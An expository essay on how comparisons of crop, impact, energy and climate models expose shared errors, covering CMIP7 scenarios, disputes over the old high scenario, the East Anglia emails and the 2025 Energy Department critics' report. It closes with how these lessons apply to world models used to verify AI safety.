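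The blind results varied widely, but their median was close to the measured yield at all four sites. After calibration, more than half of the simulated yields were within 13.5% of the measurements, which is about how much yields vary in ordinary wheat trials. The blind round is the better evidence because the modellers could not adjust their models to fit the measured yields, but it covered only one season at each site.

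Asseng and colleagues also simulated a late-century climate with about twice as much CO2 in the air. The standard deviation of the models' yield changes was 20 to 30% of their average, and calibration reduced this spread only slightly. Keeping only the half of the models that best matched yields across the four sites widened the spread a little. As with climate models, the models that performed best under present conditions did not give more similar projections.

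The models' results differed much more for heat than for CO2. Several groups had improved their models using experiments that released extra CO2 over wheat in open fields. For an extra 180 parts per million, most simulated yield gains fell within the measured range of 8 to 26%. Differences between models grew quickly once warming passed 3 °C, and nobody had tested any of the models against high CO2 and high temperature together.

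Asseng and colleagues also estimated how many models a study needs. They drew random subsets of the models and called a projection robust if its spread stayed within 13.5% of the average. For up to 3 °C of warming and 540 parts per million of CO2, a robust projection needed at least five models. This criterion measures how well the models agree, so five models that all simulate the effects of heat wrongly could still meet it. Five models that share code would also amount to fewer than five independent ones.

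### From emissions to impacts

A projected harvest depends on a chain of models. An emissions scenario drives a climate model, whose output is too coarse and biased to use directly for a farm or a river. Researchers correct this output against observations, add local detail and feed it into a crop or water model. The Inter-Sectoral Impact Model Intercomparison Project (ISIMIP) prepares the corrected climate data once and gives it to teams working on crops, water, forests, health and other subjects. The teams also share assumptions about factors such as population and land use, so that differences between their results come mostly from the impact models.

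To find out which link adds the most uncertainty, researchers run every impact model with every climate model. Take two imaginary crop models that lose 3% and 7% of their yield per degree of warming. (Measured losses for wheat range from 3 to 10%.)

| | Crop model P | Crop model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Climate model with 2 °C of warming | −6% | −14% |
| Climate model with 3 °C of warming | −9% | −21% |

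Switching climate models changes the average loss by 5 percentage points, from 10 to 15%. Switching crop models changes it by 10 points, from 7.5 to 17.5%, so the choice of crop model has the larger effect.

Replacing the 3 °C climate model with one that warms by 5 °C changes the losses in the bottom row to 15% and 35%. Switching climate models then changes the average loss by 15 percentage points, and switching crop models changes it by 14. The choice of climate model now has the larger effect, although the crop models are the same.

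Asseng and colleagues used 26 wheat models and 16 climate models, and found that the wheat models contributed more of the uncertainty. They note that climate models usually contribute most of the uncertainty in studies that vary the parameters of a single crop model. Such studies leave out structural differences between crop models, so they understate the uncertainty that comes from crop modelling. *State-of-the-art global models underestimate impacts from climate extremes* (Schewe et al., 2019) reports that in other sectors, impact models and climate models often contribute similar amounts of uncertainty.

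Impact researchers can rarely use all the climate models. Running 12 crop models with 5 climate models under 3 scenarios takes 180 simulations, and with 40 climate models it would take 1,440. ISIMIP prioritized five climate models in its CMIP6-based round. Two of them, from Britain and France, have a climate sensitivity above the IPCC's "likely" range, so a plain average over the five gives these high-sensitivity models 40% of the weight. Reporting results by warming level instead of by year avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't help people who need to know when an impact is expected.

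The choice of climate models also complicates comparisons between generations of yield projections. In 2021, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues in AgMIP published global projections that were much worse for maize, and better for wheat, than the previous generation's. Both the crop models and the climate models used to drive them had changed, and the new climate models included the two with high sensitivity. The bleaker outlook for maize is therefore partly due to the change in climate models.

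Impact studies also come late. Preparing the CMIP6 scenarios and running the climate models took from 2015 to 2020, and impact researchers could begin only after that (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*). The IPCC's last report on impacts could make only limited use of the results.

### Impact models and the summer of 2003

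In the summer of 2003, a heatwave and drought in Europe killed as many as 70,000 people and ruined crops. Schewe and colleagues used this event to test impact models in several sectors at once. They ran the models on observed weather instead of a climate model's output, so errors in simulating the climate could not affect the result. For most sectors, they measured how far 2003 departed from the long-term average, in standard deviations.

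They found 38 severe impacts, meaning a departure of more than one standard deviation or more than 10 extra deaths per 100,000 people. The models underestimated 20 of them:

| Sector | Severe impacts observed | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | 5 gauges | 0 |
| Maize yield | 5 countries | 4 |
| Wheat yield | 9 countries | 7 |
| Plant growth | 2 regions | 1 |
| Hydropower | 9 countries | 3 |
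| Heat deaths | 8 cities | 5 |

For crops, a country counts as underestimated if at least three-quarters of the models fell short. In the other sectors, every model had to.

The table makes the errors look more one-sided than they were, because it includes only cases where the real impact was severe. At 5 of 12 river gauges, most models simulated a severe drop in flow that did not happen, and the single hydropower model gave similar false alarms in 10 of 25 countries. But the worst underestimates are too large for this selection to explain. Maize yields in France and Italy fell three to four standard deviations below normal, and few if any of the 12 crop models simulated a drop close to that size.

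Irrigation explains part of the failure in France. The crop models assumed that farmers could always get enough water, but rivers in maize-growing areas were running low. Simulated French yields became more realistic when the researchers switched irrigation off. Water models matched the largest drops in river flow well, so part of the information the crop models lacked was already available in another field. Comparing crop models only with each other would not have revealed the mistake, because they all made the same assumption.

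The estimates of heat deaths came from statistical relations between temperature and mortality in 1990–2000, a period without a comparable summer. For Turin, the models gave no extra deaths, while a study of the actual records found more than 60 per 100,000 people. Even a corrected relation might not hold in later heatwaves. Europe had another heatwave in 2006, and far fewer people died, possibly because cities were better prepared.

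Schewe and colleagues tested the models on only one event, on a continent with good records, and think they may do worse in poorer countries with less data. Still, the test suggests that studies using these models probably understate the damage from extreme heat to crops and ecosystems.

### Energy models and the scenarios in the IPCC's database

The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University has compared energy models since 1976. A working group of modellers and users picks a policy question, each team runs the same cases, and the group discusses why the results differ. The Forum's members popularised the motto that modelling is for insights, not numbers.

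The IPCC needs numbers too, and gets many of them from integrated assessment models. These models join the energy system, the economy, land use and a simple climate, and often look for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. For AR6, modelling teams could submit scenarios to a public database. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), in *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database*, gives a total of 3,131 scenarios from 191 versions of models, including national ones. For the global assessment, Kikstra and colleagues (2022) report that:

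- teams submitted 2,266 scenarios during a 22-month open call
- about three-quarters of these passed vetting
- 1,202 also met the further criteria for a climate assessment, in which a simple climate model estimates the warming.

Vetting can detect errors in a scenario's recent emissions, but it cannot show that a model correctly predicts how an economy would respond to a high carbon price in 2060.

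The 1,202 AR6 scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, because modelling teams could submit as many as they liked. Four models supplied about two-thirds of the scenarios, and one study supplied about half, according to *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, a summary by the Norwegian climate institute CICERO of its own researchers' work.

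The German model REMIND produced 42% of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C. Removing it changes several of the IPCC's headline results:

| Median for 1.5 °C scenarios | All models | Without REMIND |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gases by 2030, from 2019 | 43% | 50% |
| Cut in CO2 by 2030, from 2019 | 48% | 56% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% |

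Governments cited the 43% figure at the 2022 UN climate summit. REMIND's scenarios cut emissions more slowly at first than other models' scenarios do, so the figure depends partly on how many scenarios REMIND's users happened to submit. The 50% figure also depends on who submitted scenarios, so it isn't necessarily the right answer either.

The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gases, 2098, is even more sensitive to which scenarios are included. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios in the IPCC's main 1.5 °C category reach net zero this century, so the median scenario, the 49th, is almost the last to do so. Many scenarios in the largest study, ENGAGE, stay above net zero until 2100 by design. Removing ENGAGE moves the median to 2084, while removing certain other models or studies pushes it past 2100.

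Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, borrow the remedy that climate scientists use for near-copies. Each scenario gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{R_i\,Q_i}{D_i}$$

where $R_i$ is its relevance to the question, $Q_i$ is its quality and $D_i$ grows with the number of similar scenarios. They judge similarity by emissions, the economy, energy use and methods of cutting emissions. Weighting for similarity alone moves the median net-zero year from 2098 to 2088, but most other results change little.

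*Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025), the paper behind CICERO's summary, concludes that weighting by model or study is not a straightforward solution. Teams write scenarios to answer different questions, so the median of their answers is not a finding about the world, however the scenarios are weighted. Energy modellers also lack a good equivalent of the perfect-model test, because any model used in place of the real economy would itself contain disputed assumptions about how people behave.

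Organised comparisons would prevent part of the problem. *AR6 scenarios database* (2023) proposes copying CMIP. Researchers would openly choose gaps that matter for policy, design peer-reviewed comparisons to fill them, and publish scenarios as soon as teams submit them. For AR7, IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites teams to contribute to an open community database. Access should improve, but submission is still voluntary, so a few prolific teams could dominate again.

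### The new scenarios for CMIP7

Climate modellers can run only a handful of scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed seven for CMIP7, and several integrated assessment teams turned the descriptions into numbers. The organisers then chose one version of each for climate models to run. Hausfather put the final emissions through a simple climate model in September 2026:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Model | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
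|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | GCAM | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then deep cuts | WITCH | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | IMAGE | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | Stronger cuts begin around 2040 | COFFEE | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
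| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5 °C as plausible | REMIND-MAgPIE | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-negative | More overshoot, then large-scale CO2 removal | AIM | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |

The range is narrower than in CMIP6, whose main scenarios gave 1.5 to 4.7 °C in the same climate model. The upper end fell because renewable energy has become cheap, many governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The lower end rose because emissions in the old low scenarios started falling in 2020, which did not happen.

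Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, and admit this is a subjective judgement. They give no probabilities, because estimating them would take assumptions that many researchers reject. They expect the extremes to be less likely than the middle, but warn against treating the medium scenario as the most likely. They also ask the teams to leave out damage from climate change, so that impact researchers don't count it twice. The high scenario is therefore plausible only on the assumption that 3 °C of warming would not itself slow the economy.

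Each scenario in the table comes from a different model, so the gap between "high" and "medium" reflects differences between GCAM and IMAGE as well as differences in policy. This matters little to a climate modeller, who only needs a range of emissions, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a policy rollback would do. A better comparison would use both scenarios from the same model.

The low end also depends on bold assumptions. The low-to-negative scenario stores about 1,750 billion tonnes of CO2 underground by 2150. Hausfather compares this with a published "prudent" limit of 1,460 billion tonnes, although that limit has an uncertainty range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion.

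### The dispute over the highest scenario

The old top scenario was RCP8.5 in CMIP5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 in CMIP6, both named after a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, describe how the dispute about it developed. When researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, it was at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Over the previous decade, global emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by almost 50%. Some papers called the scenario "business as usual", which made an extreme case sound like the expected one.

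Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario. Critics argued in 2017 that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Its defenders replied that scientists need to study dangers that appear only at high warming, and that thawing soils and other feedbacks could also add greenhouse gases to the atmosphere.

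Most older scenarios from the energy models also assumed that the price of solar power would fall much more slowly than it did, which made a coal-based future look more competitive than it was.

The retirement of the top scenario became a political story in May 2026, when President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, and it does not produce the scenarios. Lower emissions also don't refute a scenario, because it is not a forecast. But many researchers and journalists had mistakenly used RCP8.5 as one. Hausfather estimates that real progress explains about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap in projected warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policies, and that the rest exists because the old scenario was never likely.

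The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, wants researchers to reconsider tens of thousands of studies that used the old high scenarios. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he also points out that the projected fossil CO2 emissions in the new high scenario fell from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes between April and July. The April figure was a placeholder, but a change of a fifth shows how wide a range of emissions could count as "as high as plausible". How well an older study's results hold up depends on how it used the scenario. An estimate of crop losses at 3 °C may still be sound, while an estimate of expected losses in 2100 is probably too high.

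In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke objects that too few people make the scenarios. Of the 29 people who created the illustrative dataset, 16 work at two institutes, one in Austria and one in Germany. This is a fair concern. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) also found that a small group of men in Western Europe and the United States dominates integrated assessment research. But Pielke is wrong that the public had no chance to comment. Van Vuuren and colleagues held an open review in 2024, and the journal held another.

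Warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the new, lower high-end scenario if the climate responds more strongly than expected. A planner who used RCP8.5 as a stress test can instead use the upper end of the new scenario's warming range.

### Where comparison works best

Three conditions explain most of the differences between these fields:

| Field | Data for testing | Shared theory | Stability of the system |
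|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | New harvests every year, and field experiments | Good on plant growth, weaker on extreme heat | Plant biology is stable, but farmers change varieties and methods |
| Rivers | Long gauge records, including droughts | Conservation of water, with competing formulas for evaporation | Physics is stable, but people build dams and divert water |
| Energy and economy | Good records of past prices and emissions, but no repeatable experiments | Little agreement on how people and firms decide | Technology, politics and behaviour keep changing |

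Crop modellers benefit most from comparison, because they can trace a disagreement to a process such as heat stress and test that process in a field. Water modellers can run similar tests against past droughts. Energy modellers can't observe what would have happened in the 2010s under a different carbon price, and they also disagree about basic method. *The power of bridging decision scales* (2025) describes three families of climate-policy model that represent human decisions in different ways, and proposes linking them. Linking could bring more kinds of behaviour into one model but wouldn't make it easier to test.

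Without good tests, energy modellers may treat one another's results as the standard. A reviewer of *This is FRIDA*, which introduces a new integrated assessment model, suggested comparing the model's projections with existing ones such as those from AR6. This is a sensible way to find programming mistakes or odd assumptions, but a new model may also disagree with existing ones because it correctly includes something they missed, as a model with rapidly falling solar prices would have done in 2005.

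## Answering critics of the models

Critics of climate models make several complaints, and each needs a different answer. A false statement needs correcting, and withheld data need publishing. Evidence can settle whether models warm too fast. The charge of groupthink is the hardest to answer, because agreement among scientists can't refute it.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was very high, which was badly wrong. The glaciologist Graham Cogley and colleagues showed in 2010 that, to disappear by then, the ice would have had to shrink 25 times as fast after 1999 as it had in the previous four decades. Critics reasonably asked what else the IPCC had missed if its review had not caught such a large error.

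The date in the chapter came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting a glaciologist's remark. IPCC rules allowed such sources but required authors to check their quality. Most of the IPCC's glacier experts were working on the physical science report, which did not contain the claim. Japan's government asked how certain the statement was, and another reviewer pointed to research on growing glaciers, but neither comment led to a correction.

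The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, almost three years after governments accepted the report. No climate model produced the date, so the error is evidence about the IPCC's review, not the models.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, shortly before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit compiles a temperature record that modellers use to test their climate models, but it builds no climate models itself.

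The critics' best argument was about access to data. The unit's director, Phil Jones, had refused to share his weather station data with one critic because the man wanted to find something wrong with it, even though looking for faults is the point of an independent check. Jones had also asked a colleague to delete emails about the IPCC's 2007 report after an outsider requested such correspondence under freedom of information law.

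The most quoted email described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures inferred from certain tree rings, which fall after about 1960 although thermometers show warming. For the cover of a 1999 brochure, Jones had replaced the end of the tree-ring curve with thermometer data. Readers needed to know this, because tree rings that fail to record recent warmth may also have failed to record earlier warm periods.

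Three British inquiries reported in 2010: one by a parliamentary committee, one by a scientific panel led by Lord Oxburgh, and a broader one led by the former civil servant Muir Russell. None found that the scientists had fabricated data. Oxburgh's panel was surprised that the scientists had not worked more closely with statisticians. Muir Russell's team did not doubt the scientists' honesty, but found a consistent failure to be open and called the brochure's graph misleading.

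The university had commissioned two of the three inquiries, so critics questioned their independence. Muir Russell's team had a good answer, because it had downloaded public station data, written its own code in less than two days, and found much the same warming as the unit. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the existing temperature records, later started Berkeley Earth, which built a new record from many more stations and also found much the same warming. These results are more convincing than a committee's verdict because they came from people with no stake in the original record. The university released almost all of its station data in 2011.

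The emails also gave some support to the charge of groupthink. In 2004, Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to redefine peer review. One was by the economist Ross McKitrick, who argued that urban and industrial development had exaggerated the warming trend. The report cited his paper but dismissed its conclusion, and McKitrick complained that it gave no good evidence for this. Jones's intention was improper, but he was one of many authors and did not succeed.

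### What the IPCC changed

In March 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council reported that August. Its main recommendations had mixed success:

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Adopt a conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one in 2011 |
| Create an executive committee that includes outsiders | Created the committee without outsiders |
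| Elect an executive director | Kept an appointed secretary |
| Strengthen the review editors | Revised their guidance |
| Enforce stricter rules for sources without peer review | Tightened the rules and generally excluded newspapers and magazines |
| Reply in detail only to the most important comments | Kept the duty to answer every comment |
| Explain how authors reach their confidence ratings | Asked authors for a traceable account |

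The rules on sources and review editors address the glacier error most directly. The IPCC was less willing to give outsiders a role in running it, although their involvement would have helped to answer the charge of groupthink.

### What the episodes did to public trust

In a 2013 paper, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared national surveys of Americans from before and after the emails. Between late 2008 and January 2010, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83% to 74%. The emails can't explain the whole drop, since only about 29% of people had heard of them. About half of those who had followed the story, or at most 15% of the public, said it had reduced their trust in scientists. Most of the loss of trust was among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic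 values. The United States was also in a deep recession, which may have made climate change a lower priority for people.

Belief in warming had recovered to 70% in the same survey series by September 2012. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith (2014) studied internet searches and found sharp spikes in sceptical terms around both the emails and the glacier error, but no effect lasting more than a few months. Searches measure interest, though, and people may stop searching because they have made up their minds.

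### Scientists who want a different kind of model

Some of the most serious criticism comes from people who build the models. In *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change* (2019), the physicist Tim Palmer and the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens accept that people are warming the planet. But they consider current models unfit for many regional questions, because errors in the simulated climate can be as large as the changes users want to know about. They doubt that decades of small improvements will fix this. They want countries to pool staff and computers, as physicists do at the CERN laboratory, and build global models with a grid fine enough to simulate storm systems directly.

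The obstacle is computing. Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of points in both horizontal directions and requires twice as many time steps, so it takes about eight times as much computing. Going from 100 km to 3 km takes roughly

$$\left(\frac{100}{3}\right)^3 \approx 37{,}000$$

times as much, even with the same number of vertical layers. A centre that can afford one such run can't also repeat it 50 times to measure internal variability, or try many values for the remaining parameters. Even a 3 km grid can't resolve cloud droplets or small-scale turbulence. And if a few large projects replaced dozens of models, an error in one of them would be harder to notice.

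The European Union has adopted part of the idea in Destination Earth, which runs very fine global simulations, but CMIP still depends mostly on coarser models. Running both kinds seems sensible, since each can expose errors in the other. Palmer and Stevens have identified a real weakness, but nobody has yet shown that finer grids make projections more reliable in all respects.

### Five critics write a government report

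A "red team" is assigned to attack a conclusion that a "blue team" defends. The physicist Steven Koonin proposed such an exercise for climate science in 2017, with several exchanges and a commission to moderate them. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, liked the idea, but the White House stopped it.

In March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited Koonin, McKitrick and the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer to review the science. All five were known critics of mainstream assessments. They began in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. When the Department of Energy published their report on 29 July, the EPA was already using it to justify repealing its 2009 endangerment finding. This finding, that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars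 and power plants.

In *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) say they accepted the work only on condition that no official would edit it. They chose topics they thought other assessments had played down. They make four main arguments against the models.

CMIP6 models give climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.7 °C, so Christy and colleagues think they offer little guidance. They prefer estimates from historical data, especially one by the independent researcher Nic Lewis. He reworked the review by Sherwood and colleagues and got 2.2 °C, with a likely range of 1.8 to 2.7 °C. Christy and colleagues also cite the Max Planck Institute's decision to tune its model towards 3 °C.

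The criticism of the raw model range is fair, but the IPCC had already allowed for it in its 2021 projections, as the climate modeller Veronika Eyring told McSweeney and colleagues at Carbon Brief. The criticism applies better to impact studies that simply averaged the models.

Lewis's estimate is a serious contribution to a continuing debate, but it is hard to reconcile with recent measurements. With the round numbers used earlier for forcing (2.7 watts per square metre) and warming (1.2 °C), a sensitivity of 2.2 °C implies an energy imbalance of about 0.5 watts per square metre. The observed average for 2013–25 was 1.12. The forcing would have to be about 3.3 for the implied imbalance to match the observed one.

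The disagreement also matters less for this century than it seems. Christy and colleagues themselves call the transient response, the warming at the moment CO2 doubles, a more useful measure. Lewis's range for it is 1.25 to 2.0 °C, and the IPCC's is 1.2 to 2.4 °C. The middle of Lewis's range is only about 10% below the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 °C.

**Warming of the air above the surface.** McKitrick and Christy found in 2020 that every CMIP6 model they tested warmed the lower and middle atmosphere more than the average of the observations from 1979 to 2014. This is the critics' strongest evidence, and the IPCC accepts much of it for the tropics. It concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that models exaggerate warming in the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1 °C per decade. This may be because the models are too sensitive, but wrong aerosol forcing or internal variability could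 also contribute.

**Surface warming.** Christy and colleagues use graphs by Nicola Scafetta in which only the models with low sensitivity match warming since 1980. The CMIP6 average has indeed warmed too fast since 1970. But RealClimate (2026) objects that many of the group's claims ignore internal variability, and that Scafetta's model tests are unreliable. Suppose ten runs of a model warm by 0.22 °C per decade on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the Earth warms by 0.18. The Earth's warming is 1.3 standard deviations below the average, which is unremarkable. An analyst who wrongly uses the standard error of the average, 0.03/√10, instead finds a gap of more than four standard errors and rejects a model that may be sound.

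Models simulate too much warming in the US Corn Belt. Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, reply that the region covers less than 1% of the planet, and that changes in land use and natural variability have offset much of its warming. They find that across the Northern Hemisphere, models are as likely to underestimate a region's warming as to overestimate it. The error matters for projecting maize yields in the Corn Belt, but it is poor evidence about how well models simulate global warming.

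### The replies

The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised more than 85 experts, who wrote over 400 pages in the 30 days allowed for public comment. They accuse the five authors of selective citation, misrepresenting studies and using faulty statistics. Nearly 11% of the citations are to the authors' own work, compared with 2.4% in the IPCC's 2021 physical science report. This partly reflects the team's size, since five people can cover fewer specialities than the IPCC report's 234 authors. Dessler and Kopp also found that the five leave the Earth's falling reflectivity out of their argument for low sensitivity, although they discuss it in a later chapter and it may mean that clouds amplify warming strongly.

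The reply has faults too, and Dessler and Kopp expected some because of the deadline. In *Science is Not Team Sport*, Pielke argues that the scientists defended weak positions on extreme weather and the highest emissions scenario because they would concede nothing. He also objects to their statement that a lack of significant trends doesn't mean that changes are not occurring. Dessler and Kopp are right about this, though a trend that nobody has detected can't count as an observed change. If a record is long enough to reveal a real trend only 30% of the time, 70% of such records will show no significant trend even though one exists.

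The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, began a separate review when the EPA proposed the repeal. More than 200 people and organisations responded to their request for information, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. In *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (September 2025), the National Academies' committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. It noted that all climate models, whatever their sensitivity, project further warming as greenhouse gases increase. This matters more to the legal question than whether sensitivity is 2.2 or 3 °C, because lower sensitivity would reduce the harm without removing it.

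### The lawsuits and the repeal

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. US law requires federal advisory committees to meet openly and include a balance of views, and the plaintiffs argued that the group's five members had worked in secret and all held the same view. The department disbanded the group on 3 September, the day after the comment period closed. RealClimate predicted that nobody would now answer the comments properly.

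Judge William Young ruled against the government on 17 September. His final judgment, on 30 January 2026, declared that the group was subject to the law. According to Friedman's news report, the department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or assemble balanced views. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered the release of the group's records a sufficient remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case. He ruled on how the department had set up the group and did not decide whether its science was right. The department still presented the report on its website in May 2026.

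The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 but said it did not rely on the report. States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes a July motion in which the challengers dispute how far the EPA had moved away from the report. The EPA had argued that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile because the effect on the climate would be so small. The challengers say that the proposal based this argument on the report, and that the final rule replaced it with a new analysis that the public had no chance to comment on.

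*EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups had also sued over the EPA's procedures in June. By mid-August, the appeals court had set no timetable for arguments on the main case, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), another post that favours the repeal. The report therefore helped to launch the repeal, but the courts may decide the case without ruling on climate models.

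### Withdrawal from the IPCC and cuts to research

The US government has also pulled back from the institutions the five authors criticised. In April 2025, when Wright's group was already at work, the government dismissed the scientists preparing the next National Climate Assessment, more than 400 of them according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). In January 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop participating in and funding the IPCC. American scientists can still become IPCC authors if other organisations nominate them, but their government gives up its say over the wording of summaries.

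Thousands of scientists have left federal agencies, and the administration has sought to cut billions of dollars from climate research and equipment, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have ended funding for NOAA's laboratories, including GFDL. NASA's Goddard Institute lost its New York offices in 2025. That December, the White House announced plans to break up NCAR, which develops CESM2 and whose code underlies the largest family of climate models.

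These cuts do not correct the errors that Christy and colleagues describe. NCAR's own scientists ran the ice-age test that showed CESM2's climate sensitivity was too high. Losing such centres would leave fewer people able to find faults in the models, and fewer independent models to compare.

### Red team or open review

The 2025 exercise differed from an IPCC assessment at every stage:

| | Energy Department group | IPCC |
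|---|---|---|
| Selection of authors | The energy secretary chose all five | Governments and observer organisations nominate, and elected scientists choose |
| Review before publication | Eight department employees | Outside experts and governments, in three rounds |
| Duty to reply | None to public comments | A written, published answer to every comment |

In *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025), Curry says that the internal reviews were useful and led to fairly minor changes. But the public could not judge the reviews, and a court had to order the government to name the reviewers. In emails released by the Department of Energy, Koonin wondered whether posting the draft the reviewers had seen would reveal "too much of how the sausage was made". In its *Notice of availability* (2025), the department said only that it might use public comments to help plan future research.

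One advantage of a red team is that its critics are free to question assumptions that people within the discipline share and may not think to challenge. According to The Japan Times (2025), Koonin welcomed the scientists' reply as exactly the discussion he had hoped for. But his 2017 proposal depended on further exchanges and a neutral moderator. The department disbanded the group after the first round, so neither side had to concede a point.

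Open review can include critics without giving them control. Christy was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report. Pielke wants a single national assessment in which opposing experts must record where they agree and differ. The American Physical Society tried something similar in 2014. Koonin chaired a day-long workshop where physicists questioned Christy, Curry and four other climate scientists with differing views. The society published the transcript, so readers could see which claims held up under questioning. That format would suit the dispute about tropical warming, where both sides accept much of the evidence but disagree about its cause.

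## Applying these procedures to world models used to verify AI

Engineers usually test an AI system on many inputs, but they can't test every situation it will meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that the system is safe instead. In this approach, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to that model. The proof may be absolute or may only put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

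Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system running a power grid will never overload a line. If the world model leaves out how hot weather reduces the load a line can carry, the line can still fail even though the proof is valid. The proof is only as reliable as the model, so someone has to assess the model.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

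| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are hidden in the AI system's training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect. Testers check whether it gives enough credence to models that people have built, for example in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect, possibly drafted by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
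| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One AI system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it. Climate models don't fit the scale neatly because their equations of motion come from physics, but nobody has proved that their cloud formulas are sound simplifications of that physics, and no outside reviewer audits all their code.

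Published models can share an error, as almost all climate models do about the tropical Pacific, and a learned system that relied on them would pass the Level 2 test while repeating that error. If its developers had also trained it on the same literature, its agreement with published models would be poor evidence of its accuracy, much like a climate model's match with the data used to tune it.

### The British programme changes course

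Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent general-purpose models had all been more capable than he expected, and that such models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for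 mathematical modelling and proof. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can define a program's behaviour far more exactly than an economy's. For models of climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is easier to check but is a much weaker standard, since two climate models can each be consistent and still give climate sensitivities 3 °C apart.

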